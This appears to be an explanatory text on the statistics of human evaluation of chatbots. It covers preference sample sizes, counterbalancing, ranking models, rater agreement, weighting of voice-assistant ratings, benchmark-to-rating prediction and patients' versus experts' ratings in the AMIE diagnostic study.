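Suppose the travel company wants to know whether more than half of users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. If the true share is p, the number of independent comparisons it needs is approximately:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which would also detect a preference for B. The 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. For a true win rate of 55%, the formula gives ((0.98 + 0.418) / 0.05)², or about 780 comparisons. A win rate of 70% requires fewer than 50 comparisons, 60% about 195, and 52% about 4,900. Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

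Smith and colleagues had an average of 324 conversation comparisons for each pair of agents on each question. That is enough to reliably detect a true win rate of about 58%, but not one of 55%. Their conflicting results on model size (49% to 60% on the preference question) may therefore be partly noise.

Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, argue that researchers should fix the number of conversations in advance. They criticise Smith and colleagues for collecting conversations until the result was significant. Smith and colleagues describe their method a little differently, saying they estimated how many hours a significant result would take. Still, stopping at the first significant result does raise the risk of a false alarm. The risk is about 14% instead of 5% if two chatbots are equally good and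 a researcher tests after each fifth of the data.

For comparisons of replies, Liu, Lange and colleagues planned 196 turns per pair, which they say is enough to detect a difference of 10 points between two bots' win rates. That many turns is enough to detect a bot winning 60%, which is 10 points above an even split but 20 points above the other bot's 40%. Detecting a 10-point difference between the bots, 55% against 45%, needs about 780 turns.

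The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If each volunteer makes five choices, and one person's choices correlate at 0.2, the company needs 780 × (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 1,400 comparisons. Liu, Lange and colleagues collected 199 turns for one pair of bots from only 20 conversations. They found no consistent sign that winning one turn gave a bot an advantage in the next, but 20 people are still a small sample of users.

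In their study, the smallest bot scored highest, at 94%, when workers saw one bot at a time and marked whether its replies were appropriate. But when workers had to choose between its replies and those of a larger bot with the same training, it lost 39% to 61%. Some workers may have approved everything, which the researchers couldn't detect when there was only one reply to judge. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only 11 to 13 conversations per bot.

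### The same people rate and choose

New volunteers at the Dutch children's helpline De Kindertelefoon practise through role-play in which a counsellor plays the child. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) compared two virtual children that could take the counsellor's place. The rule-based one matched each message to an entry in a fixed list of intentions and picked a prewritten answer. The other used a language model to interpret messages, word its answers, and improvise when nothing on the list fitted.

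The 37 participants were graduates recruited online, not helpline volunteers. After a short training video, they talked with each virtual child for 15 minutes about bullying at school. The researchers randomised the order of the two agents and the stories, and slowed the rule-based agent so that both took 15 to 25 seconds to reply. After each conversation, participants rated the child from −3 to +3 on items from the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire. At the end, they had to say which child they preferred.

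| Average rating | With language model | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Overall experience (24 items) | 0.46 | −0.02 |

Twenty-six participants (70%) preferred the agent with the language model, and 11 preferred the rule-based one. The 95% confidence interval for the share preferring the language model runs from 53% to 84%, so the study gives good evidence that most such people prefer it but little evidence of how large the majority is. With 37 choices, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if about 72% of people shared it. The differences in ratings of human-like behaviour, attitude and overall experience were statistically significant, but those in natural behaviour and engagement weren't.

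The ratings suggest that the agent preferred by 26 to 11 might still be mediocre, which the preference question alone could not have shown. That agent scored only 0.14 for natural behaviour, barely above neutral. Al Owayyed and colleagues also compared both agents with 29 artificial agents that other people had rated on the same questionnaire. The agent with the language model did better than 25% of them and the rule-based one better than only 5%. This comparison is a bit unfair because most of the 29 are assistants, and even a realistic portrayal of a distressed child who doesn't know what to do will score badly on items about performance.

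Al Owayyed and colleagues had already asked four outsiders to rate individual replies from 1 to 7. The language model's replies averaged 6.30 and the prewritten ones 6.28. Nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The prewritten replies may also read well on their own, and the rule-based agent's main weakness may be that it often picks the wrong one.

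Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, also had the same people do both tasks. Thirty-eight participants each went through about half of a 23-turn negotiation exercise. At each turn, they chose between a language model's reply and a human writer's, then rated both. The language model's reply got less than half of the votes in 20 of the 23 turns. Yet Lu and colleagues report no significant difference in average ratings on five of six qualities, including overall quality. However, their test may not have compared averages. When a statistical model allows the gap between the two kinds of reply to change from turn to turn, its basic estimate of that gap applies to the start of the conversation, unless the researchers recentre the turn numbers.

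On a five-point scale, the model's rating for overall quality fell relative to the human writer's by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points from the first turn to the last. But the share of people choosing the model's reply showed no significant trend, perhaps partly because a choice records only which reply is better, not by how much.

### Which agent came first

People who try two agents judge the second with the first in mind. One helpline participant wrote that the conversation "went better than the first one". If everyone had tried the rule-based agent first, nobody could tell how much of the 70% was due to the language model and how much to the order.

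Suppose 50% of people prefer the agent with the language model when they use it first, and 70% when they use it second. A study that always puts it second will report 70%, while a study in which half the participants start with each agent will report 60%, because the order effects cancel out. Giving each order to the same number of people is called counterbalancing. Assigning the order at random usually comes close to an equal split. If 22 of 37 people use the agent with the language model second, the expected result is 62%.

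Three agents can be presented in six orders, and a researcher can use them all equally often. Using only ABC, BCA and CAB puts every agent in every position once, but B comes straight after A twice and never straight before it. If A is so good that whatever follows it looks poor, B is at the greatest disadvantage. Four agents have 24 orders, but four of these (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB) are enough to put each agent in each position once and straight after every other agent once.

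Counterbalancing doesn't remove order effects that are stronger for one agent than the other. The rule-based child may seem much worse to people who have just talked to a fluent one, while the fluent one gains little from coming second. The average difference is then larger than it would be for people who talk to only one agent. Researchers can check for this by comparing ratings from the first conversations alone, but they then use only half the data and lose the benefit of having the same person rate both agents.

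The order of replies on a single screen also affects which ones people pick. Liu, Lange and colleagues showed replies in random order and let some workers pick more than one. Across all their two-bot comparisons, workers picked the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%. With four replies, they picked each of the first two 34% to 35% of the time and each of the last two 28%. A bot that always appeared first would gain about as much as it would from many real improvements.

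### Ranking three or more agents

Researchers can ask people to rank three or more agents. Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-mediated domain-specific voice agents*, had 30 people talk to three voice agents about sustainable textiles and rank them for use in a shop. All three ran on GPT-3.5. "Vanilla" was the plain model, "Assistant" was a friendly helper with some knowledge of textiles, and "Expert" steered conversations back to textile recycling and reuse.

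| Agent | First | Second | Third | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14 | 9 | 7 | 1.77 |
| Vanilla | 12 | 7 | 11 | 1.97 |
| Expert | 4 | 14 | 12 | 2.27 |

The average rank is the simplest summary. Assistant's is (14 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 7 × 3) / 30 = 1.77, the best of the three. If people had no real preferences, every agent's average would be close to 2. The Friedman test measures whether the averages are further apart than chance would readily make them. With n people, k agents and R as the sum of an agent's ranks (53, 59 and 68 here), the statistic is:

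12 / (n × k × (k + 1)) × (sum of the squared R values) − 3 × n × (k + 1)

This comes to 10,914 / 30 − 360 = 3.8. If there were no real preferences, a value at least this high would turn up about 15% of the time, so the ranking is weak evidence that Assistant is best. Zhong and colleagues tested only the first places and also found no significant difference, though the result was closer to significance (p ≈ 0.06). Expert looks worse on first places than in the full ranking because Expert had the most second places.

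The Plackett–Luce model turns rankings into a strength for each agent. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. People first choose a favourite from all the agents, each with a probability proportional to its strength, and then choose again from those that are left. If the strengths are a, b and c, then:

probability of the order A, B, C = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

With only two agents, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose we set the strengths of Assistant, Vanilla and Expert to 14, 12 and 4, the number of times each came first. Expert should then come second with a probability of 14/30 × 4/16 + 12/30 × 4/18 = 0.21, or about 6 times in 30, but it came second 14 times. Fitting the model to the complete rankings would give a figure between these two, but one strength per agent doesn't easily describe an agent that few people rank first and many rank second.

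Sometimes no order is right. Suppose thirty travellers rank three booking chatbots:

- Ten families rank them A, B, C.
- Ten business travellers rank them B, C, A.
- Ten students rank them C, A, B.

Twenty of the thirty prefer A to B, twenty prefer B to C, and twenty prefer C to A. Each traveller's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle. Every chatbot has an average rank of 2, the Friedman statistic is 0, and the Plackett–Luce strengths are equal. The company would conclude that its customers don't care which chatbot they get, even though each group has a clear favourite. Li and colleagues looked for such circles among seven chatbots and human speakers and found none, but those chatbots differed a lot in quality. Circles are more likely among agents that are about equally good and suit different people.

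Ranking also becomes tiring as the number of agents grows. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) suggests combining the two methods, because ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons can be far better for ordering the best agents. With twenty candidate chatbots, the travel company could use ratings to discard the bad ones and then compare the rest.

### How far outside judges agree

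Comparisons remove the problem that one person may give a 4 where another would give a 3 for the same experience, but people can still disagree about which agent is better. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had language models play both the user and an agent that books hotels and restaurants. The simulated users had different personalities, and some versions of the agent adapted to them. For 175 pairs of dialogues, two people each judged which agent the user would have found more satisfying, or whether they were about the same.

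The two judges gave the same answer for 47.4% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce about 35% agreement, so kappa was only 0.19. On pairs where neither judge called a tie, they agreed 65.1% of the time and kappa was 0.30.

Disagreement on this scale makes a study much less sensitive. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each judge finds it independently with the same probability. For two judges to agree 65% of the time, each must be right about 77% of the time. If agent A is really better in 60% of pairs, it will win only 0.6 × 0.775 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 55.5% of the judgements. The number of comparisons needed to detect its advantage rises from about 195 to 650. Some pairs may have no right answer, because two sensible people can want different things from a booking agent.

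AI judges agreed with the human judges more often (59.0%, kappa 0.34) than the humans agreed with each other. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take this as support for the AI judges. It suggests that the AI judges pick up opinions people share, but there were no real users, so nobody could check whether the human or AI judges were right about satisfaction.

Agreement was much higher in *HEART* (2026), where fifteen people compared each pair of replies to someone seeking emotional support and kappa was 0.67. Both replies continued the same conversation, which probably made them easier to compare than two whole dialogues that went different ways. Outsiders can also guess users' judgements of single replies reasonably well. When Liu, Lange and colleagues had experts re-judge 60 conversations, the experts agreed moderately (0.44 to 0.51) with the people who had held them.

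Some of the variation comes from the choice of statistic. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports agreement of 0.52 to 0.87 between people who rated chatbot sessions from 1 to 5, but it uses Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance differently from kappa. The correction alone can change the result substantially. If two judges each call 90% of conversations good and agree on 85% of all conversations, kappa estimates chance agreement as 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17. The simplest version of Gwet's statistic estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives (0.85 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.82.

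## Voice assistants: combining several ratings into one score

A questionnaire usually produces several ratings, but a company that has to pick one chatbot wants a single number. How researchers combine the ratings can determine which chatbot scores highest. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people talk to voice assistants and rate them on five scales, and they published enough figures to test different ways of combining the ratings.

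The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online. Each had one conversation of up to ten minutes with one of seven models, so nobody compared two models directly. About 111 people rated each model. Two of the models produce speech themselves. The other five write text, which OpenAI's speech synthesiser gpt-4o-mini-tts read aloud. All seven models were released in 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already out of date.

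By design, a fifth of the conversations were open chat, two fifths followed scenarios based on real chat logs, and two fifths were tasks such as booking a flight, in which the assistant had to operate simulated software. During these tasks, a panel showed participants which steps the assistant had completed. Participants also earned a dollar if their task was completed, and missing out on it may have lowered their ratings of the assistant's other qualities as well as its effectiveness.

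Afterwards, participants rated overall recommendation, understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness from 1 to 6. On the rating page, they read that they should be critical, that 3 and 4 meant typical performance, and that 6 was only for truly outstanding experiences. Average recommendation scores ranged from 3.34 to 4.98, so they weren't all near the top. But scores given under these instructions aren't comparable with scores from studies without them.

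### Scenarios from real chat logs

The scenarios came from two collections of typed conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from a website where people try out language models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected another million by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to keep the transcripts.

Gan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn suitable conversations into scenarios, each with a title, two or three sentences of background and three to five conversation goals. They rejected conversations that needed specialist knowledge, pictures or outside tools, and those with sensitive content. This gave 500 candidate scenarios from each collection. Another model, o4-mini, then checked the scenarios and improved them for spoken conversation. In one scenario, the participant wants to lose weight, especially around the belly, and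 needs a workout, a juice recipe that helps digestion and a week's meal plan with calorie counts. The goals include telling the assistant which foods and exercises they enjoy.

Real logs contain requests that a researcher inventing scenarios would be unlikely to think of, such as the juice example. With up to 1,000 scenarios for about 300 conversations, no single scenario can distort the result much. But the models mostly faced different requests, so the comparison depends partly on luck.

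The logs also depend on who produced them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. WildChat is closer to ordinary use, but its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts fewer than half of them as English. Newer logs aren't necessarily better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in activity late in an extended version of WildChat and used only conversations from before September 2024.

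The conversion loses some realism. It leaves out sensitive and specialist conversations, including many where a bad answer would do the most harm. The English LMSYS conversations average only 1.9 user messages, or about four turns, while the voice conversations typically had 15 to 25 turns. The goals are there partly to keep participants talking. The topics are real, but a participant may not share the goal they are given, such as losing weight.

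### The five ratings

The last column of the table gives each model's average score on automatic tests, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Recommendation | Understanding | Naturalness | Quality | Effectiveness | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 4.98 | 5.37 | 4.37 | 5.12 | 4.95 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 5.19 | 4.22 | 4.94 | 4.67 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.51 | 5.16 | 4.13 | 4.77 | 4.75 | 0.498 |
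| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 4.87 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.39 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral | 3.98 | 4.62 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 3.69 | 4.74 | 3.55 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 4.04 | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.55 | 0.384 |

Of the six differences in recommendation between adjacent models in this ranking, only the one between the top two is statistically significant.

Every model got its lowest rating for naturalness. Of the 621 people whose comments included a complaint or a suggestion, 43% mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking. Yet across conversations, naturalness had the weakest correlation with recommendation (0.63, against 0.78 for task effectiveness), and Gan and colleagues conclude that users care more about getting things done. Another possible explanation for the weaker correlation is that most participants heard the same synthetic voice, so its faults can't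 account for differences between their ratings.

The synthesiser that Gan and colleagues used seems to have had a poor voice. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had listeners compare six commercial synthesisers speaking the same lines. Some listeners judged which voice sounded more like a real person, and others judged which they would rather talk to. Gan and colleagues' synthesiser came last on both questions. Several of the others ranked differently on the two questions, so a rating of how human a voice sounds cannot replace asking people which voice they prefer.

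Even among the five models that shared a voice, naturalness ranged from 3.06 to 4.22. The item also covered flow and conciseness, which differ between models, and a halo effect may have added to the spread.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest composite score is the plain average. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written mainly for rankings of countries, points out that any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a value judgement. Averaging the four specific ratings treats naturalness and task effectiveness as equally important. It may also count some things twice. Response quality and task effectiveness correlate at 0.79, so half the score may measure nearly the same thing. The handbook adds that a high correlation alone doesn't prove double counting, because two different qualities can be correlated and each deserve its own weight.

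With equal weights, Voxtral and GPT-4o-mini-audio tie at 4.19. Suppose a company wants an assistant for casual conversation and gives naturalness 40% of the weight and the other three ratings 20% each:

- Voxtral: 0.4 × 3.85 + 0.2 × (4.62 + 4.26 + 4.04) = 4.12
- GPT-4o-mini-audio: 0.4 × 3.55 + 0.2 × (4.74 + 4.30 + 4.18) = 4.06

Another company wants an assistant for errands and gives naturalness 10% and the others 30% each:

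- Voxtral: 0.1 × 3.85 + 0.3 × (4.62 + 4.26 + 4.04) = 4.26
- GPT-4o-mini-audio: 0.1 × 3.55 + 0.3 × (4.74 + 4.30 + 4.18) = 4.32

Both leads are well within the margin of error, so neither company should treat its lead as strong evidence that its assistant is better. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating rankings with other plausible weights, and doing so here leaves most of the ranking unchanged. GPT-4o-audio is first on all four ratings, Qwen3-Omni fourth and Ultravox last, so no set of weights can change their positions. Only Gemini and GPT-4o-mini can swap places.

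Instead of choosing weights, researchers can estimate them from users' overall ratings. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed doing this with linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from the other measures. They illustrated it with invented data on 16 users of two train-timetable agents. Each measure is first converted into standard deviations above or below its mean, so that the weights are comparable. The result was:

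performance = 0.40 × task success − 0.78 × repairs

Agent A had higher task success than agent B (0.83 against 0.66), but it needed 27 repairs (utterances spent correcting misunderstandings) per conversation, while B needed 10. B therefore had the higher combined score, 0.44 against −0.44. For A to score higher, task success would have to count nearly three times as much as repairs. Fitted weights reflect what pleases users during the conversation, which may not be what matters most afterwards. For example, a railway that has to refund passengers it sent to the wrong city might want to give task success that much weight, even if its users are happier with B.

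The correlations that Gan and colleagues publish are enough to run the same regression for the voice assistants. The weights are 0.37 for task effectiveness, 0.26 for response quality, 0.20 for naturalness and 0.14 for understanding. Together, the four ratings account for about 72% of the variance in recommendation. Naturalness gets more weight than understanding despite its weaker correlation with recommendation, because it overlaps less with the other ratings.

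### What averaging hides

Voxtral and GPT-4o-mini-audio are also practically tied under these fitted weights, but participants themselves recommended Voxtral more strongly, by 0.30 points. That gap could be due to chance or to faults that none of the four items covered directly, and no set of weights can make up for a missing item. Of the people who complained about GPT-4o-mini-audio, 31% mentioned an inconsistent voice or language, compared with 7% for all models together.

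The averages also mix different kinds of conversation. In the software tasks, the average recommendation was 3.03 for Voxtral and 3.52 for GPT-4o-mini-audio. In the other conversations, the published averages imply 4.43 for Voxtral and 3.80 for GPT-4o-mini-audio. Voxtral seems better at conversation and possibly worse at software tasks. It was also given fewer software tasks (35 of 110 conversations, against 44 of 108). If these tasks had made up the planned 40% of each model's conversations, Voxtral's overall lead would shrink from 0.30 to 0.18.

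In an average, high ratings can also make up for a very low one. Suppose a booking chatbot gets 6 for understanding, naturalness and quality but 2 for effectiveness, because it booked the wrong month. Its average is 5, the same as that of a chatbot with 5 on everything. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four ratings and takes the fourth root, gives the first chatbot 4.56 and the second 5. The size of this penalty depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers are coded from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, the two scores are 3.34 and 4, a larger gap. A company that can't tolerate wrong bookings would do better to set a minimum for effectiveness and rank only the chatbots that meet it.

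Even the effectiveness rating isn't a direct measure of effectiveness. In the software tasks, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 56% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni 37%, but participants rated Qwen3-Omni's effectiveness slightly higher (3.93 against 3.80).

### Averaging an ordinal scale

Ratings from 1 to 6 are ordinal, meaning that a 5 is better than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 5 to 6. Averaging them means assuming that the steps are equal. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, object to this assumption and recommend ordinal models, which estimate the sizes of the steps from the data.

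The spacing between rating points can change which agent has the higher average. Suppose half of agent A's users give it a 2 and half give it a 6, for an average of 4.0. Agent B gets a 4 from 80% of its users and a 5 from the rest, for an average of 4.2, so B scores higher. But if the step from 5 to 6 is twice as large as the others, each 6 should count as a 7, which raises A's average to 4.5 and puts it ahead of B. A larger last step is quite plausible when the instructions reserve the 6 for outstanding experiences.

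In simulations, Howcroft and Rieser found that an ordinal model with 50 rated texts per system detected differences about as well as an ordinary linear model with 100. However, they generated the simulated ratings with an ordinal model, which gives that type of model an advantage. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) instead supports using averages and the usual statistical tests on rating scales, citing several methodologists who consider them perfectly appropriate.

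Researchers comparing two agents can check whether the spacing of the rating steps could change which one has the higher average. If one agent has at least as large a share of ratings of 2 or more, of 3 or more, and so on up to 6, its average can't be lower than the other's, however the steps are spaced. Researchers can then use the average to say which agent did better, though not by how much. If each agent has the larger share at some of these cutoffs, as A and B do, they should report the full distribution. Gan and colleagues are releasing their ratings, so others can make this check.

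### Predicting ratings from benchmark scores

Once researchers have fitted weights to users' satisfaction, they can in principle predict how satisfied users will be without asking them. Walker and colleagues suggested this but warned against applying the weights to other agents or tasks. The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it. But other researchers have applied the same idea to benchmarks.

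*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 text benchmarks with the judgements of over 2,000 paid annotators and found mostly strong correlations. It covered only four models, all versions of Llama 2 in different sizes, and any two scores that improve with size will correlate. Two unrelated rankings of four models also match perfectly one time in 24, so about seven of 160 unrelated benchmarks would match the human ranking by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a small sample.

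Results for speech were less encouraging. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) collected 7,500 interactions from 484 people and found that none of 20 audio benchmarks ranked the models exactly as users did. This is a strict test, because a benchmark fails it if even two models are swapped. The closest match was a benchmark that tests how well models guess speakers' ages, which suggests that the match was partly luck.

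Gan and colleagues used a much broader benchmark of 15,964 questions across 40 tasks, including speech recognition, trivia and operating software. Running 18 models on it took about 1,520 hours of GPU time and cost $2,400 in fees, so they looked for a smaller set of questions. They grouped similar questions and kept one from each group. When they chose the questions using 12 models and tested the selection on the other six, scores on 50 questions correlated at 0.93 with scores on the full benchmark, compared with 0.86 for 50 random questions.

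Agreement with people was lower. Across the seven models that people had rated, Gan and colleagues found that the full benchmark correlated at 0.85 with the average recommendation, and a set of 200 questions correlated equally well. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98, whereas the same correlation across 50 models would give an interval of 0.75 to 0.91. Without Ultravox, which is last on both measures, the correlation falls to 0.72.

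Five of the benchmark's 40 tasks may also measure the wrong thing. They use UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural people will find recorded speech. Girard and colleagues found that listeners judged recordings with higher UTMOS scores to be less human-like, and that the scores didn't reliably predict which voice listeners would rather talk to.

To improve the predictions, Gan and colleagues fitted a weight to each question. Because there were far more questions than models, they used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small. They left out one model at a time, fitted the weights to the other six, and correlated the predictions for all seven with people's ratings. The average correlation was 0.98 for a set of 100 questions and 0.95 for the full benchmark. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are inflated, because six of the seven predictions each time were for models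 whose ratings had been used to fit the weights.

They also ran a fairer test, in which they left out two models, fitted the weights to the other five, and checked whether the regression put the missing pair in the right order. Seven models make 21 such pairs. The full benchmark ordered 17 correctly without fitted weights and 18 with them. For the sets of 100 questions, the averages were 17.4 and 18.5. Fitting weights to people's ratings therefore put about one more pair of the 21 in the right order, but it made the predictions worse with random sets of 100 questions.

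## AMIE: patients' ratings and doctors' rubrics for the same consultations

Patients mostly can't tell whether a diagnosis is right, so researchers who test medical chatbots ask experts too. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) collected patients' and experts' judgements of the same consultations. They compared 20 primary care doctors with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. The language model behind that version, PaLM 2, is long out of date, but the method is still worth studying closely.

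### Two consultations for every scenario

The study follows the format of a common medical exam in which trained actors play patients and examiners mark the candidate. Twenty actors, half in Canada and half in India, worked from 159 scenario packs, each with a correct diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives. For each scenario, the actor had one text consultation with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order, each lasting up to 20 minutes. The actors didn't know which was which, and both AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

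After each consultation, the actor filled in a questionnaire, and AMIE or the doctor listed three to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first, and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. Three specialists in the relevant field, who could see the correct diagnosis, then rated the transcript and the recommendations. The researchers used the median of the three ratings.

This is a within-subject design, and the random order on average balances out carry-over effects, such as an actor telling the story better the second time.

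### Where the questions came from

Most of the questions come from tools that the medical profession already uses to assess doctors:

| Source | Items for actors | Items for specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Patient questionnaire of the General Medical Council, the UK regulator of doctors | all | none |
| PACES, a clinical exam of the UK's Royal College of Physicians | 4 | 16 |
| A review of best practice in communicating with patients | a checklist on building a relationship | 6 |
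| Questions on diagnosis and treatment | none | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 32 |

The researchers did not change the General Medical Council's questionnaire, but they had to turn the exam's marksheets and the review's recommendations into five-point scales. They refined the wording in pilots until doctors in the US, India and the UK used the scales in similar ways. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* calls this approach pragmatic and says that it could be validated further.

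The actors and specialists had only four questions in common: whether AMIE or the doctor had understood the patient's concerns, addressed them, shown empathy, and looked after the patient's welfare. Their other questions about the consultations differed, so agreement between the two groups means less than it may seem to.

### From answers to significance tests

Tu and colleagues report each question separately instead of combining them into a composite score. For their charts only, they converted every answer to a scale from "very favourable" to "very unfavourable". A "yes" to a yes/no question became "favourable", so answers to these questions could never be "very favourable".

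The researchers tested for differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on pairs of ratings. Suppose that in six scenarios, an actor's rating of AMIE minus the rating of the doctor is 2, 1, 0, 1, −1 and 3 points. The test drops the zero and ranks the other five differences by size, ignoring the sign. The three differences of one point share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets a 2, and the larger ones get 4 and 5. The ranks in AMIE's favour add up to 4 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 13, against 2 for the doctor. If AMIE and the doctors were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this lopsided would occur in 8 of the 32 possible combinations of signs. The p-value is therefore 0.25, which is too high to conclude that AMIE and the doctors differ. The analysis leaves out scenarios in which the actor answered "cannot rate" for either side.

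Running the test on 26 questions creates another problem. If AMIE and the doctors were equally good on all of them and the questions were unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. Tu and colleagues dealt with this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The standard procedure has three steps:

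1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1/m × 0.05, the next with 2/m × 0.05, and so on, where m is the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and declare it and all smaller ones significant.

With five questions and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Four would be significant without a correction. Only one would be significant with the stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01.

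The correction matters most when few results are significant. In Nandkumar and Peternel's comparison of shopping assistants, for instance, the difference in performance (p = 0.048) would no longer be significant, because the limit for the fourth-smallest of 13 p-values is 0.015. But when 25 of 26 results are significant, the limit for the 25th-smallest p-value is 0.048, so the correction changes almost nothing.

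The researchers used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in diagnostic accuracy. They drew 159 scenarios at random from the original 159, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Neither the correction nor the bootstrap accounts for the small number of doctors. Each doctor handled about eight scenarios, and a curt doctor is probably curt in all of them. If the results for the same doctor correlate at 0.2, for instance, the 159 pairs contain about as much information as 159 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 66 independent ones. Large differences would still be statistically significant, but marginal ones might not be.

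### Nearly a clean sweep

The actors rated AMIE significantly higher than they rated the doctors on 25 of 26 questions, and the specialists did so on 30 of 32. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the researchers counted only the top diagnosis or up to ten. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), reports 24 of 26 for the actors, but it covered only 149 scenarios and had one specialist per case.

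The exception among the actors' questions was whether AMIE or the doctor acknowledged mistakes. The question applied only if there had been a mistake and someone had pointed it out, so only 46 scenarios (29%) counted. Even that seems high, because a scenario counted only if both AMIE and the doctor were rated, and it is hard to believe that both made a mistake that was pointed out in so many scenarios. Some actors probably answered when they should have chosen "cannot rate".

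The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in whether they made things up, or in whether they rightly advised the patient to see someone in person or by video. These may be two of the most important questions on the list for safety.

The 25 of 26 are not necessarily 25 separate findings, because a halo effect could produce much the same result. The tests also show that differences exist, but not that they are large.

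The specialists' high scores for agreement with each other may mostly reflect how rarely they put AMIE below the doctor. Kappa was above 0.6 for 31 of the 32 questions and above 0.8 for most, but Tu and colleagues calculated it only for whether a specialist had rated AMIE at least as highly as the doctor, with ties counting in AMIE's favour. They also used Randolph's kappa, which always sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible answers. Suppose each specialist rates AMIE at least as highly in 97% of cases and picks the other 3% at random. Two specialists will then agree in 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2% of cases, and kappa will be (0.942 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88, even though they have no shared view of any individual case. Tu and colleagues defend using this version in the supplement on the grounds that other statistics work badly when nearly all answers are the same, which is true.

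### What an actor can judge

The supplement includes the doctor's and AMIE's consultations for one scenario. Patricia Wilson, 45, had chest pain and a heavy feeling in her left arm two hours ago, but the pain has gone. The probable diagnosis is angina or a type of heart attack. The doctor asks sensible questions, then tells her that her problem "needs to be escalated" and that she should go to the emergency room if the pain comes back. AMIE explains that the cause could be angina or acid reflux, describes the tests she is likely to have, and urges her to get examined in person immediately.

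Anyone playing Patricia can tell that AMIE explained more, but it takes medical knowledge to see the more serious difference, that the doctor's advice lets a woman with a possible heart attack stay at home. The actor also couldn't have judged the doctor's diagnosis, because the doctor never told her what it was. The doctor put acute coronary syndrome, which covers both angina of this kind and heart attacks, at the top of a list that only the specialists saw.

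Patients' ratings are therefore good evidence of courtesy and clarity, but not of whether the diagnosis was right. Yet the General Medical Council's questionnaire also includes a question about whether the doctor provided an appropriate treatment plan, and a patient who answers "yes" may only mean that the plan sounded reasonable.

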